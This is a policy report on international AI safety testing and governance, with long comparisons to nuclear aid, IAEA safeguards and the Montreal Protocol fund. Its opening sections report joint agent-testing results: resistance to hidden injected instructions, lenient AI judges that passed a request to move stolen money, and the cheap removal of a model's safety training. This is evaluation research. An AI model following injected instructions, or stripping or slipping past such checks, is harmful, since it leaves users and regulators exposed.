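The Canadian institute's work on Farsi shows why reading the agents' steps matters as much as counting passes. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and a regulator who saw only the scores would have concluded that the agents were more careful in Farsi. The Canadian team read their steps and concluded that the agents were less able to follow the instructions. It expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

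In the hacking part, the British, Australian and European institutes gave two models the same tasks under different settings. Raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A tester who overlooked such faults could underestimate how dangerous a model is.

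### How the methods changed

The organisers applied lessons from each exercise to the next. In the third, they hid the AI judges' verdicts from the human checkers because some participants had worried that the verdicts would influence them. They also used two AI judges instead of one and asked the checkers to record details beyond pass or fail, such as invented facts and contradictions between an agent's reasoning and its actions.

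Even so, agents' behavior was harder to judge than chat answers. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human checkers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. When they disagreed, the AI judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both judges classified the request as harmless.

The network's 2026 guidance recommends that testers check an automated judge's scores against human judgements on a representative sample before relying on them. This advice is useful for a new institute with a small budget, because an automated judge is cheap and its scores look precise even when they are wrong.

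### What Kenya learned and what it still lacks

Kenya has the network's only African institute, and its participation is the best evidence of what a newer member gains. The institute could have tested a model in Kiswahili on its own, but it needed the other institutes' results to know whether a weakness was specific to Kiswahili or common to many languages. In the second exercise, the two models' Kiswahili scores differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category, a gap that a ministry choosing between them could not have predicted from their English results.

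Kenyan staff could also compare how well automated judges worked in different settings. In the second exercise, the AI judge disagreed with the Kiswahili checkers on no more than 5% of answers. In the third, Kiswahili was among the three languages with the most disagreement. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks had changed, but it is a good reason not to assume that a judge that worked for chat will also work for agents.

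The other members also learned from Kenya. For the third exercise, Kenyan staff wrote ten new fraud tasks, some of which referred to the mobile-money service M-Pesa. The institutes translated these with the other tasks, so the exercise tested models on Kenyan scams in nine languages. The Singaporean team, which prepared the Hindi version, replaced M-Pesa with a service better known in India.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded every member's role in all three joint testing exercises and found no record of Kenya running a model. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own system and supplied the scoring rules. Adan and colleagues note that some work may have gone unreported, and that the division of work may have been a choice, since Canada, a wealthy country, has no record of running a model either.

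Kenya now needs no one's permission to repeat the second exercise's language test, because Singapore put the test data on Moonshot, its open-source testing software, and anyone can download the two models. But Kenya's institute seems to lack the computing power, which is an unusually well-defined gap for a donor to fill. Adan and colleagues found that the institute has permanent staff and a continuing mandate but, on the public record, no computers of its own for testing.

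### Testing a model is not overseeing a data centre

An institute can test a commercial model over the internet from almost anywhere, and an open-weight model on any suitable machine. The institute does not need to visit the building where customers use the model, and would learn little about that building from the test.

| What a host's regulator wants to know | Can a model test show it? | What else would help |
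|---|---|---|
| Does this model help with fraud in the local language? | Yes, for the version tested | Native speakers to check the answers |
| Is the data centre running that same version? | No | The operator's records, or a comparison of the model files |
| Who is renting the chips? | No | Identity checks on customers |
| Is a customer training a new model? | No | Usage logs and power readings |

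The second row matters because a customer can cheaply remove a tested model's safety training. An institute could test the altered version only after a regulator had found it and obtained access. The common evaluations proposed at Bridgetown would have the same limitation.

The government of a host country has one advantage over a testing institute elsewhere, in that it can make access for testers a condition of an operating licence. The British institute depends on the goodwill of developers. Such a condition would probably work best for companies that offer their own models from the site, since they know what is running there.

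### Hosts outside the network

Of the six countries with the largest data-centre plans outside the United States and China, South Korea and Canada belong to the network, while the Emirates, India, Saudi Arabia and Brazil do not. By Europe 2031's count, the four non-members account for about two-thirds of the gigawatt-scale capacity announced in the six countries. Malaysia is not a member either.

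Malaysia launched a regional alternative, the ASEAN AI Safety Network, when it chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2025, and Kuala Lumpur will host the secretariat. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, described the network as a platform for cooperation on training, safeguards and preparing regulators, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026). At a panel in New Delhi in February, he argued that countries need institutions that outlast a single government and the means to enforce standards, as summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

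This has done little so far to fill the gap. The description fits a forum for officials better than a laboratory or an inspectorate. The region's digital ministers adopted a guide to data centres in January 2026, also on Malaysia's initiative, but it concerns sustainable development.

Malaysia's plan for its own institute is more promising. According to *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*, the government announced the plan in July 2026, and the institute's duties will include safety assessments, simulated attacks on models and technology transfer through international partnerships. The article reports no tests. It also says that AI Malaysia, a new state body, will act as the national AI security institute, so the government still has to clarify how the two will divide the work.

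Singapore belongs to both networks, so it could help the new institute start quickly. The second joint exercise included Malay, and testers found that models confused it with similar languages and sometimes gave harmful advice after a warning. Malaysian staff could rerun the exercise's Malay prompts on the models their ministries use and compare the results with Singapore's.

### Can a voluntary network last?

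Members take part voluntarily, and a few do most of the technical work. Singapore and Britain helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each. Richer members can also draw on more outside help. For the second exercise, Australia used experts from five research organisations and companies, listed in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Adan and colleagues argue that giving a country like Kenya more access on the same terms would leave it dependent on others. They want every participant to run models directly and lead at least one part of an exercise.

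The network's record partly answers this criticism. There is no record of France, South Korea or the EU's AI Office running models in the second exercise, but all three did so in the third. Kenya moved from checking answers to writing tasks. Members can take on harder work over time, although Kenya cannot yet test independently. The third exercise was also the largest, even though the United States did not take part. Participants used an American version of one of the hacking tests, which suggests that shared tools can remain useful when the member that made them is absent.

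The lack of a fourth exercise is more worrying. Adan and colleagues had found none by October 2026, more than a year after the third. Models have improved since that exercise, and some agents that lacked the skill to finish a harmful task in 2025 may have successors that can finish one. The members have kept meeting and publishing guidance, but guidance does not give a new institute the practice it would get from a joint test.

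Voluntary cooperation works fairly well for improving methods, because members want the results and a member that stays away does little damage to the others. It works much less well for oversight, because a company or government with something to hide can decline to take part. In October 2026, about 400 scientists argued that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough and called for an international body to oversee the containment of AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious incidents (Report.az, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The institutes could supply such a body with tests and trained staff, but governments would have to give it the right to use them.

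## Nuclear assistance: agreements between two states and the IAEA

Governments have given nuclear assistance through both bilateral agreements and multilateral funding since the 1950s. The United States and other suppliers sell reactors and fuel under agreements with individual countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, runs an aid programme funded by its members. Like advanced chips, nuclear technology is dual-use. A reactor that generates electricity also produces plutonium, which a state could use in a bomb. Nuclear inspectors have had a legal right to enter facilities for decades, whereas an AI safety institute usually needs a developer's voluntary cooperation to examine an unreleased model. The nuclear record is long enough to show which promises recipients kept and which checks worked.

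### What a section 123 agreement requires

Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, American companies cannot export reactors, their main parts or reactor fuel to a country that has no cooperation agreement with the United States. Kerr and Nikitin (2026), in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, set out nine conditions for agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. In substance, they require that:

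- the IAEA applies safeguards (accounting, monitoring and inspection) to all the country's peaceful nuclear activities, including those that use no American technology
- safeguards on everything the United States supplies continue forever
- the country uses none of it for explosives or any other military purpose, and protects the material from theft
- the country gets American consent before it passes material to anyone else, enriches or reprocesses it, or stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium
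- the United States can demand everything back if the country tests a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement with the IAEA.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel. Both have civilian uses, but they are also the two main ways to make bomb material.

The consent rights keep the supplier involved after delivery. They also cover nuclear material that the recipient produces with American equipment, such as plutonium made in an American reactor. But the United States can give its consent many years in advance. Japan at first had to ask before sending used fuel to Europe for reprocessing, but in 1988 it received 30 years of advance consent. The United States allowed India to reprocess on condition that it first build a new plant under IAEA safeguards. A 2010 arrangement set out how American officials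 could inspect physical security at two such plants.

An agreement does not guarantee sales, because the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still has to license exports. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review the text, and a standard agreement takes effect unless Congress passes a law against it. Congress could scrutinize the Emirati chip deal far less, because it had not received the text.

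The Act also requires exports to stop if the recipient country tests a nuclear device, seriously violates an IAEA safeguards agreement or breaks the terms of the cooperation agreement itself, among other grounds. This makes a cut-off more likely than under an export rule that leaves the decision to officials, although the president can waive it on national security grounds. Congress can also withhold cooperation for reasons unrelated to nuclear safeguards. It approved an agreement with China in 1985 but set conditions on export licences, then suspended cooperation after the Tiananmen Square crackdown. The agreement could not be implemented until March 1998.

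### The Emirati agreement of 2009

The United Arab Emirates accepted two conditions that no earlier American agreement had contained. It promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, and it agreed to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States licensed any exports. An Additional Protocol widens the IAEA's right to information and access, so inspectors can look for undeclared nuclear activities. If the Emirates broke the promise on enrichment and reprocessing, the United States could end cooperation and require the return of equipment and material.

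The UAE kept both promises. Its Additional Protocol took effect in December 2010, a year after the agreement did. It has since built four power reactors at Barakah with a South Korean consortium but has no known enrichment or reprocessing plant.

The United Arab Emirates gave up relatively little, which helps explain why it complied. It had no enrichment industry to close, and enrichment is seldom economical for a country with only a few reactors. It also needs foreign fuel and services for as long as its reactors run, so its suppliers keep their leverage. The UAE's 2025 AI framework contains no comparable public commitment.

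President Obama told Congress that the agreement could serve as a model for the region, and a State Department spokesman called it "the gold standard". But by December 2013 the administration had decided not to require the same promise from every partner. In its 2014 agreement, Vietnam stated only an intention to buy fuel on international markets, and put this in the preamble.

A document attached to the Emirates' nuclear agreement with the United States promises the Emirates terms no worse than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. Saudi Arabia declared in November 2025 that it had completed nuclear negotiations with Washington, but no Saudi agreement appeared on Kerr and Nikitin's September 2026 list. If Saudi Arabia obtains the right to enrich uranium, the Emirates could ask to reopen its own terms. A country that hosts large-scale AI computing and accepts strict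 conditions before its neighbours do might want a similar clause.

Some specialists would rely less on such renunciations. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite proposals to give inspectors more access and better tools. Suppliers might also build and operate the reactors themselves as "black boxes". This resembles the plan for American companies to run the main AI systems at Stargate UAE.

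### How the IAEA separates aid from inspections

Under its statute, the IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it for weapons. It promotes the technology through its technical cooperation programme, which provides equipment, experts, training and fellowships. In 2007 the programme spent over $93 million in 122 countries and territories, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Projects have helped countries control tsetse flies, breed better crops and treat cancer, and some have supported nuclear power.

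Most of the money comes from a pooled fund. The United States provides about a quarter of the budget, but a US official in Vienna told GAO that the US government gives up control of the money once it has paid. Governments propose projects, IAEA staff develop them, and a board of 35 member states approves them.

A different department carries out the inspections, under a separate safeguards agreement with each state. The agency must try to ensure that nobody uses its assistance for military purposes. However, a country can receive aid without accepting inspections of all its nuclear activities, and GAO found that many did:

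| Recipients of IAEA assistance | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 62 states and territories without an Additional Protocol in force | 2007 | $43.2 million |
| 17 states and territories without a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force | 2007 | $6.7 million |
| India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1997–2007 | $24.6 million |
| Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism | 1997–2007 | $55.7 million |

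The head of the programme told GAO that it had "no good countries and [...] no bad countries", and that including as many as possible mattered more than excluding some for political reasons. The State Department partly agreed, arguing that paying its full share helped maintain international support for the agency, including for safeguards. This is a serious argument, because inspectors depend on governments' cooperation, and a poor country may value the agency mainly for its cancer equipment. But by assisting states that resist inspection, the agency gives up a source of pressure on them.

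In September 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. The agency did not restrict its projects there until February 2007, after the UN Security Council had passed a resolution limiting IAEA assistance to Iran to purposes such as medicine, farming and safety. The agency restricted 22 of about 55 projects. Its officials told GAO that the staff had no power under the statute to stop assistance to a country, even after such a finding. The board could have restricted assistance without waiting for the resolution.

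The board was more lenient with Syria. In November 2008 it approved a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant while inspectors were still investigating whether Syria had secretly built a reactor. The United States objected at first, but dropped its objection after receiving assurances that the agency would monitor the project closely. The agency could refuse a clearly dangerous request, as it did in 2006 when Iran asked for help with a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons.

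Donors had little information with which to identify dangerous requests. American experts reviewed 1,565 proposals from 1998 to 2006, but received only the titles for 97% of them. The experts still flagged 43 proposals as possible proliferation risks, and the IAEA approved 34 of those. The State Department could document its response to the experts' concerns in only one case. The IAEA also granted about 1,600 fellowships a year, but did not systematically track whether former fellows were still working on peaceful programmes.

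None of this proves that the aid helped anyone build a nuclear weapon. The State Department said that no project in the four listed countries had been shown to contribute to a weapons programme. GAO replied that officials could not be sure with so little information, and that the agency had prevented it from assessing the internal reviews. Two years later, GAO was still urging the government to carry out its recommendations.

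GAO's criticisms of how the IAEA tracked results apply even to harmless projects. The IAEA had not updated its performance measures since 2002, and its officials acknowledged that the measures did not capture outcomes, such as the number of additional cancer patients treated or new safety regulations issued. It also did not routinely check whether countries kept up the work after a project ended. A UN fund for AI would also fail to measure outcomes if it counted only computers and course attendance.

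The IAEA will help a country that has not accepted full inspections, but bilateral agreements partly make up for this because the United States will not normally sell such a country a reactor. Since 1978 Washington has generally required customers without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, adopted a similar requirement in 1992. India is an exception because a 2006 law let the president waive several of the Atomic Energy Act's conditions for it. Suppliers usually give countries the incentive to accept safeguards, and the IAEA checks that they comply. Chip exporters have no equivalent inspectorate, so BIS has to provide the incentive and check compliance with its own staff.

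### Does civil nuclear help spread weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 bilateral nuclear cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000 and found that assistance with peaceful nuclear technology makes recipients more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb. The link was strongest for countries that also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor increased the likelihood.

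Civil nuclear assistance gives a country trained people, equipment and sometimes material, which makes a later weapons programme cheaper. A government that feels threatened may then decide to build a bomb it would otherwise have found too expensive or difficult.

Multilateral aid may carry the same risk. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Brown and Kaplow linked proliferation to IAEA assistance with the nuclear fuel cycle, meaning the production, use and disposal of nuclear fuel. They did not find the same link for assistance with cancer treatment or pest control. Together, the two studies suggest that the kind of technology matters at least as much as whether the aid is bilateral or multilateral, although neither compares the two directly.

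*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) challenges this conclusion for power reactors. Its dataset has one entry for each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, and records whether the country had a power reactor and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons the following year. The one-year gap is meant to reduce the risk of confusing cause and effect, since a government that already wants a bomb may build reactors as cover. The approximate numbers of programme starts in the table are calculated from Miller's percentages.

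| Country's position in a given year | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme | Approximate starts |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% | 11 in 5,418 country-years |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% | 4 in 780 |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 14 in 5,606 |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 1 in 592 |

Only the top half of the table supports the usual fear about reactors. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, so they might be better able to build a bomb anyway. To account for this, Miller estimated nine statistical models, combining each of three measures of nuclear energy with each of three sets of control variables. Nuclear energy was associated with a lower chance of pursuing weapons in seven of the models, but none of the nine results differed clearly from zero.

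In one model, countries with nuclear energy had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year, which would raise an annual chance of 0.20% to about 0.28%. The model counted reactors under construction and controlled for economic and industrial capacity. Having a basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by more than seven.

The study includes only about 15 programme starts, so a single case can change the result. Before controls, countries with reactors operating or under construction had about 2.7 times the odds of starting a weapons programme that other countries had, and the result was close to statistically significant. Without Iran, the figure falls to about 2.1 and is far from significant. Iran's reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, so its classification is debatable. Miller acknowledges that such rare events make an effect hard to detect.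 The study is good evidence against a very large effect of power reactors, but it cannot rule out a moderate one.

Fuhrmann and Miller also measured different things. Fuhrmann counted signed agreements, including those for research, while Miller counted power reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement related to nuclear power but never began building a reactor. Both findings could therefore be right if general know-how helps a weapons programme but running a power industry brings restraints.

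Fuhrmann's result is harder to interpret because of how suppliers choose recipients. In a separate study of suppliers, Fuhrmann found that governments give nuclear help to strengthen allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. A country with a dangerous neighbour may therefore be more likely both to receive help and to want a bomb. Statistical controls for security threats reduce this problem but probably cannot remove it.

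Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civil cooperation can often hamper developing countries' capacity to make weapons. This is a useful objection to the idea that more help always produces more skill, but Miller's explanation is more useful to an AI regulator because it concerns checking and punishment.

Miller proposes that two things restrain countries with nuclear energy programmes from seeking weapons. First, intelligence agencies have more chances to notice a weapons programme beside an energy programme, which involves foreign contractors, large buildings and, usually, inspections. Second, sanctions harm these countries more. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

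In the 1970s, the United States used this sort of pressure when Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan tried to import enrichment or reprocessing technology. In each case, the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking the exports or tightening the safeguards. Countries that avoided a public energy programme were harder to stop. In 1983, while Iraq was secretly pursuing enrichment, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there and thought Iraq would need a reactor from abroad to build a bomb.

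Both restraints would apply to a large AI campus with foreign operators, which is visible to satellites and needs new chips every few years. They would apply much less to a customer renting a small share of the campus through a shell company. Iraq's turn to secret enrichment after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981 suggests that pressing the visible operators too hard could also drive some activity into hiding.

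### Destroying Soviet weapons

The most ambitious nuclear assistance dealt with weapons that already existed. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, nuclear arms remained in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. That year the US Congress passed a law, sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy them. The programme, later called Cooperative Threat Reduction, continued for more than two decades and mostly supplied equipment, construction and contractors, which are harder to misuse than cash.

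Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. By 2013 the programme's own count included:

- more than 7,600 deactivated warheads
- more than 900 destroyed land-based intercontinental missiles and nearly 700 submarine-launched ones
- 155 eliminated bombers
- 33 dismantled missile submarines.

These are unusually concrete results for an aid programme. Not all of them are due to the money, because arms-control treaties already obliged Russia to make many of the cuts. "Deactivated" means only that a warhead was no longer on a missile ready for use. Russia dismantled its warheads without American observers.

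Under a 1992 agreement, American officials could examine how Russia used the equipment, training and services they supplied, and could inspect the related records. These rights were to continue for three years after the agreement ended. They worked well for a crane or a cutting machine, but they did not entitle Americans to inspect the whole weapons complex.

The United States spent several hundred million dollars on a secure building at Mayak, in the Urals, to store plutonium from dismantled warheads. When Russia began to fill it in 2006, the two governments had still not agreed on how Americans could confirm that the plutonium came from weapons. The Americans could verify that the building met the specifications, but not that it was being used for its intended purpose.

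In another case, the Defense Department spent nearly $100 million on a plant at Krasnoyarsk to dispose of rocket fuel from old missiles. In 2002 Russia disclosed that it had used the fuel for commercial space launches. American officials could audit all spending on the plant, but they had relied on Russian good faith and had no binding commitment from Russia to deliver the fuel.

Russia let the 1992 agreement expire in June 2013. Russia was richer by then, and it objected to terms that protected American contractors from liability and gave American officials access to sensitive sites. A narrower agreement kept some nuclear-security work going, but the Defense Department's work on Russian missiles and chemical weapons stopped. In December 2014, after Russia had annexed Crimea and Western countries had imposed sanctions, Russian officials told American officials that most of the remaining joint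 work in Russia would end.

The destruction of missiles was permanent, but guarding, monitoring and auditing needed Russia's continued consent, which it withdrew when it no longer needed the help and relations had soured. A country hosting AI computing could likewise withdraw permission for inspections, so a provider would be wise to ask early for steps that are hard to undo. For example, a trained regulator with its own legal powers might keep working after a dispute with Washington, whereas foreign auditors would probably lose access to the data centers.

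#### The G8 Global Partnership

The Group of Eight, which then included Russia, expanded the work in 2002. Its Global Partnership aimed to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States, for projects initially in Russia. Priorities included destroying chemical weapons, dismantling old submarines, disposing of bomb material and finding civilian jobs for weapons scientists.

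Each donor to the partnership generally chose its own projects and negotiated its own terms with Russia, rather than paying into a pooled fund. Common guidelines called for agreed monitoring and auditing. This arrangement let countries such as Germany, Britain and Canada contribute to the work they cared about most, but it left Russian officials with many sets of contracts and donors without a joint inspectorate. The other members suspended Russia from the group in 2014, but the partnership continued in other countries.

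Chemical weapons did have an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Its staff kept working in Russia after the main American programme had ended, and in 2017 it confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. That confirmation covered only what Russia had declared, and a year later Britain accused Russia of a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury. Even so, treaty inspections continued through a political break that ended most bilateral access.

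### Proposals for an IAEA for AI

In 2023 several academics, companies and political leaders, including the UN Secretary-General, proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield (2024) set out a detailed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The agency would develop safety standards for the most advanced AI, monitor compliance and promote wider access to the technology. A related Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would bar states without a certified regulatory system from importing advanced chips.

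This would combine supplier pressure with international inspection, as the nuclear system does. A host such as Malaysia would know which standard its regulator had to meet, instead of guessing how BIS would judge its cooperation. The condition could also cover model safety, which American chip rules generally leave out.

Existing AI agreements contain only some of the nuclear conditions:

| Condition in a section 123 agreement | Closest public equivalent for AI chips in late 2026 |
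|---|---|
| International inspection of all peaceful nuclear activities | None |
| Consent before the recipient passes material on | American licences for many re-exports, and for some new users of installed chips |
| Consent before enrichment or reprocessing | No general permission needed to train or alter a model |
| Return of equipment after a serious breach | None |
| Rights over material made with the equipment | None over models trained on the chips |

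The last row could become the most important. Under a nuclear agreement, the United States keeps consent rights over plutonium from an American-supplied reactor. A host that trains a powerful model on American chips apparently needs no similar consent to copy the model, sell it or give it to its armed forces, unless an unpublished licence requires it.

#### Where the comparison holds

Like nuclear power, advanced AI depends on scarce equipment and large installations. Belfield notes that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. This should make chips easier to control at the source. It also lets a few governments set the terms for everyone else, which may make their rules less acceptable to host countries.

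One criticism of comparing AI with nuclear technology is that AI is software, which inspectors cannot seal or weigh. Belfield replies that training the most advanced models takes expensive equipment and enormous amounts of power, so an agency could monitor the training instead of the finished product. It could, for example, send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, without needing to see the customer's data. A chip that did not respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

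Other critics argue that governments do not agree on the danger, or that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, and that the IAEA has, by most assessments, been remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. The second answer is too generous to the agency as an aid provider, given GAO's findings, but it is more convincing for inspections, which governments strengthened after earlier failures.

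#### Where it fails

Nuclear inspectors can measure the material they monitor. The IAEA considers about 8 kilograms of plutonium enough that it cannot rule out a bomb, and removing material from a store reduces the amount there. Chips can also be counted, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Gomes points out that one popular website hosted more than two million public models by 2025, some of which can run on consumer hardware. Monitoring large training runs would not reveal what people later do with copies of models. Gomes therefore wants a body similar in role to the IAEA but not identical to it, and would build some safeguards into the chips.

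Belfield acknowledges that the plan also depends on the most advanced models continuing to need huge, concentrated data centres. Better algorithms, or training spread across many smaller sites, would make it much less useful.

Another difference is that nuclear inspectors have established techniques for sampling, sealing containers and checking accounts, which took decades to develop. The agency's first guidelines, from around 1960, covered only research and small power reactors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, governments recognised the need to detect undeclared activities after the 1991 Gulf War, which exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, and the Additional Protocol followed. It was in force in 146 states in 2026. Argentina and Brazil still had not signed it, although both have nuclear agreements with the United States.

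Countries that host AI data centres cannot wait as long as the IAEA and the Security Council took to deal with a single aid recipient in breach. Counting the investigation before the board's finding, that took longer than the 21 months in which the Johor campus grew seventeenfold. Belfield expected an AI agency to grow gradually out of the safety institutes' work, from joint tests to common safeguards and eventually trial inspections of data centres. By late 2026 the institutes had got only as far as joint tests, and no international body was inspecting data centres.

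A host could start with a smaller arrangement, in which an international organisation certifies the country's regulator instead of inspecting individual companies and sites. Trager and colleagues proposed this in 2023, and Belfield discusses their proposal. It would need fewer inspectors and give the government a reason to build its own staff. However, the certifier would have to check what the regulator actually does, including whether it visits data centres and acts on what it finds. Otherwise, certification could repeat a failing of the IAEA's aid programme, which funded projects for years without good measures of what they achieved.

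## The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to stop making and using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It has operated since 1991 under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts those chemicals. The fund helps countries meet a treaty obligation and usually releases money in instalments after a check on earlier results, whereas the IAEA gave technical aid even to countries that refused full inspections. The proposed UN fund for AI would also pay in stages, and the ozone fund's decades of experience show both the strengths of this method and a serious gap in it.

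### A duty to pay

The treaty first restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap chemicals used to cool refrigerators and fill insulating foam. Rich countries had released most of them, and China and India stayed out of the treaty until those countries agreed to help pay for replacements. Under the bargain the parties wrote into the treaty in 1990, rich countries had to help pay, and developing countries had to meet binding limits, usually with about ten extra years to do so.

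*Article 10* of the treaty (Ozone Secretariat) divides contributions to the fund according to the UN's scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income. Contributions must be additional to other aid. The fund "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, and it can spend money in a country only with that country's agreement.

The parties still have to negotiate the size of the budget every three years. It grew from $160 million for 1991–93 to $965 million for 2024–26, according to the Multilateral Fund. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The treaty's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the talks. The donors, who have a legal duty to pay, therefore agreed to a budget that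 covers between 41% and 57% of the estimated need.

### What counts as an extra cost

An incremental cost is the difference between what a factory spends to comply and what it would have spent anyway. When a refrigerator maker changes its refrigerant, the fund can pay for new filling equipment, protection against flammable gases and, for a limited time, higher running costs, but not for expanding the factory.

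The committee that runs the fund also caps most claims. The Multilateral Fund (2025) set out the current caps for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. The parties added HFCs to the treaty in 2016 because they warm the climate, although they do not damage the ozone layer. A maker of household refrigerators can normally receive up to $13.76 for each kilogram of HFCs it stops using, so a factory that used 100 tonnes a year could get about $1.4 million.

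The fund does not pay to convert factory capacity installed after a cut-off date, which is 1 January 2020 for some countries and 1 January 2024 for others. Without a cut-off, an investor could build a production line for the old chemical and then ask the fund to pay for its conversion.

Companies that produce the chemicals can claim for lost profits, dismantling and compensation for displaced workers. Many small countries don't produce the chemicals and use them only to service refrigerators and air conditioners. The fund pays these countries to train technicians and customs officers, buy testing equipment and prevent illegal trade. Those that use less than 15 tonnes of HFCs a year get a basic $135,000 to cut their use by 10%, while those that use 300 to 360 tonnes get $360,000. Because the sums are fixed, countries don't have to negotiate costs at length for a fairly small grant.

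### Who decides and who does the work

An Executive Committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries approves the projects. In 2025 the first group included China, Argentina and Togo, and the second included the United States, Japan and Italy. If the parties to the Protocol cannot reach consensus on a question about the fund, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither donors nor recipients can impose terms on the other.

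A donor to the Multilateral Fund that loses a vote still owes its assessed share, whereas a large voluntary donor to China's World AI Cooperation Organisation could respond by cutting its next contribution. The Multilateral Fund donor would break a treaty if it refused to pay, though it can push for a smaller budget at the next negotiation.

Four international bodies carry out most of the work: the World Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). They help governments write plans, hire contractors and report on progress. Their fees have added about 12% to project costs. The committee scores the agencies against their own business plans and asks each recipient government's ozone office to assess the agencies' service every year. Since May 2025, the agencies have also had to update those offices on spending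 and progress at least quarterly.

### Money spent and chemicals eliminated

The fund measures results in ODP tonnes, which weight each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage it does compared with CFC-11. One ODP tonne is one tonne of CFC-11 or about 18 tonnes of HCFC-22, a less damaging gas common in air conditioners. By mid-2025 the fund's projects had eliminated 498,605 ODP tonnes of production and consumption, compared with 488,766 planned. The funding approved by then averages about $8,600 per ODP tonne.

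The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* page lists 510,094 ODP tonnes as its latest count. By the end of 2025, the committee had approved $4.49 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion. By June 2026, there were 10,584 approved projects in 144 countries, 86% of them complete.

The totals depend heavily on what governments and factories report. They also include some changes that would have happened without the fund, because substitutes became cheaper and the treaty bars members from trading the chemicals with non-members. Nobody can say how much each contributed.

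Developing countries have officially ended their use of CFCs, halons and several other groups of chemicals, apart from small exemptions. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) found that almost all parties had also met their first HFC targets, and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The fund had by then approved first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries for $174.5 million, or about $1.9 million each.

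### One agreement from signature to last payment

Large recipients usually sign a multi-year agreement with the Executive Committee. China's agreement on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) is among the most important because China made 92% of the developing world's supply in 2013. HCFCs are weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that replaced many CFCs. ACHR News' *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs* (2013) reported that China would receive $95 million over four years for the first stage. In return, China had to freeze production in 2013 and cut it by 10% by 2015.

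These agreements work in a regular cycle:

1. The government and an agency propose a plan. The committee negotiates the cost, and the final agreement lists a consumption or production limit and a payment for each period.
2. The government enforces the limit, normally by giving producers and importers licences with yearly quotas.
3. An independent verifier checks whether the country stayed within it. At a chemical plant, this can mean comparing reported output with raw materials, stocks and sales.
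4. The agency submits the findings, a report on the last instalment and a work plan for the next one.
5. The committee releases the next instalment or holds it back.

The committee was still following this cycle with China in December 2024, when it approved the third payment of the second stage after examining a verification report on Chinese HCFC production in 2023 and a progress report on the previous instalment. Checks on small countries are lighter because the committee orders verification for only a selection of them.

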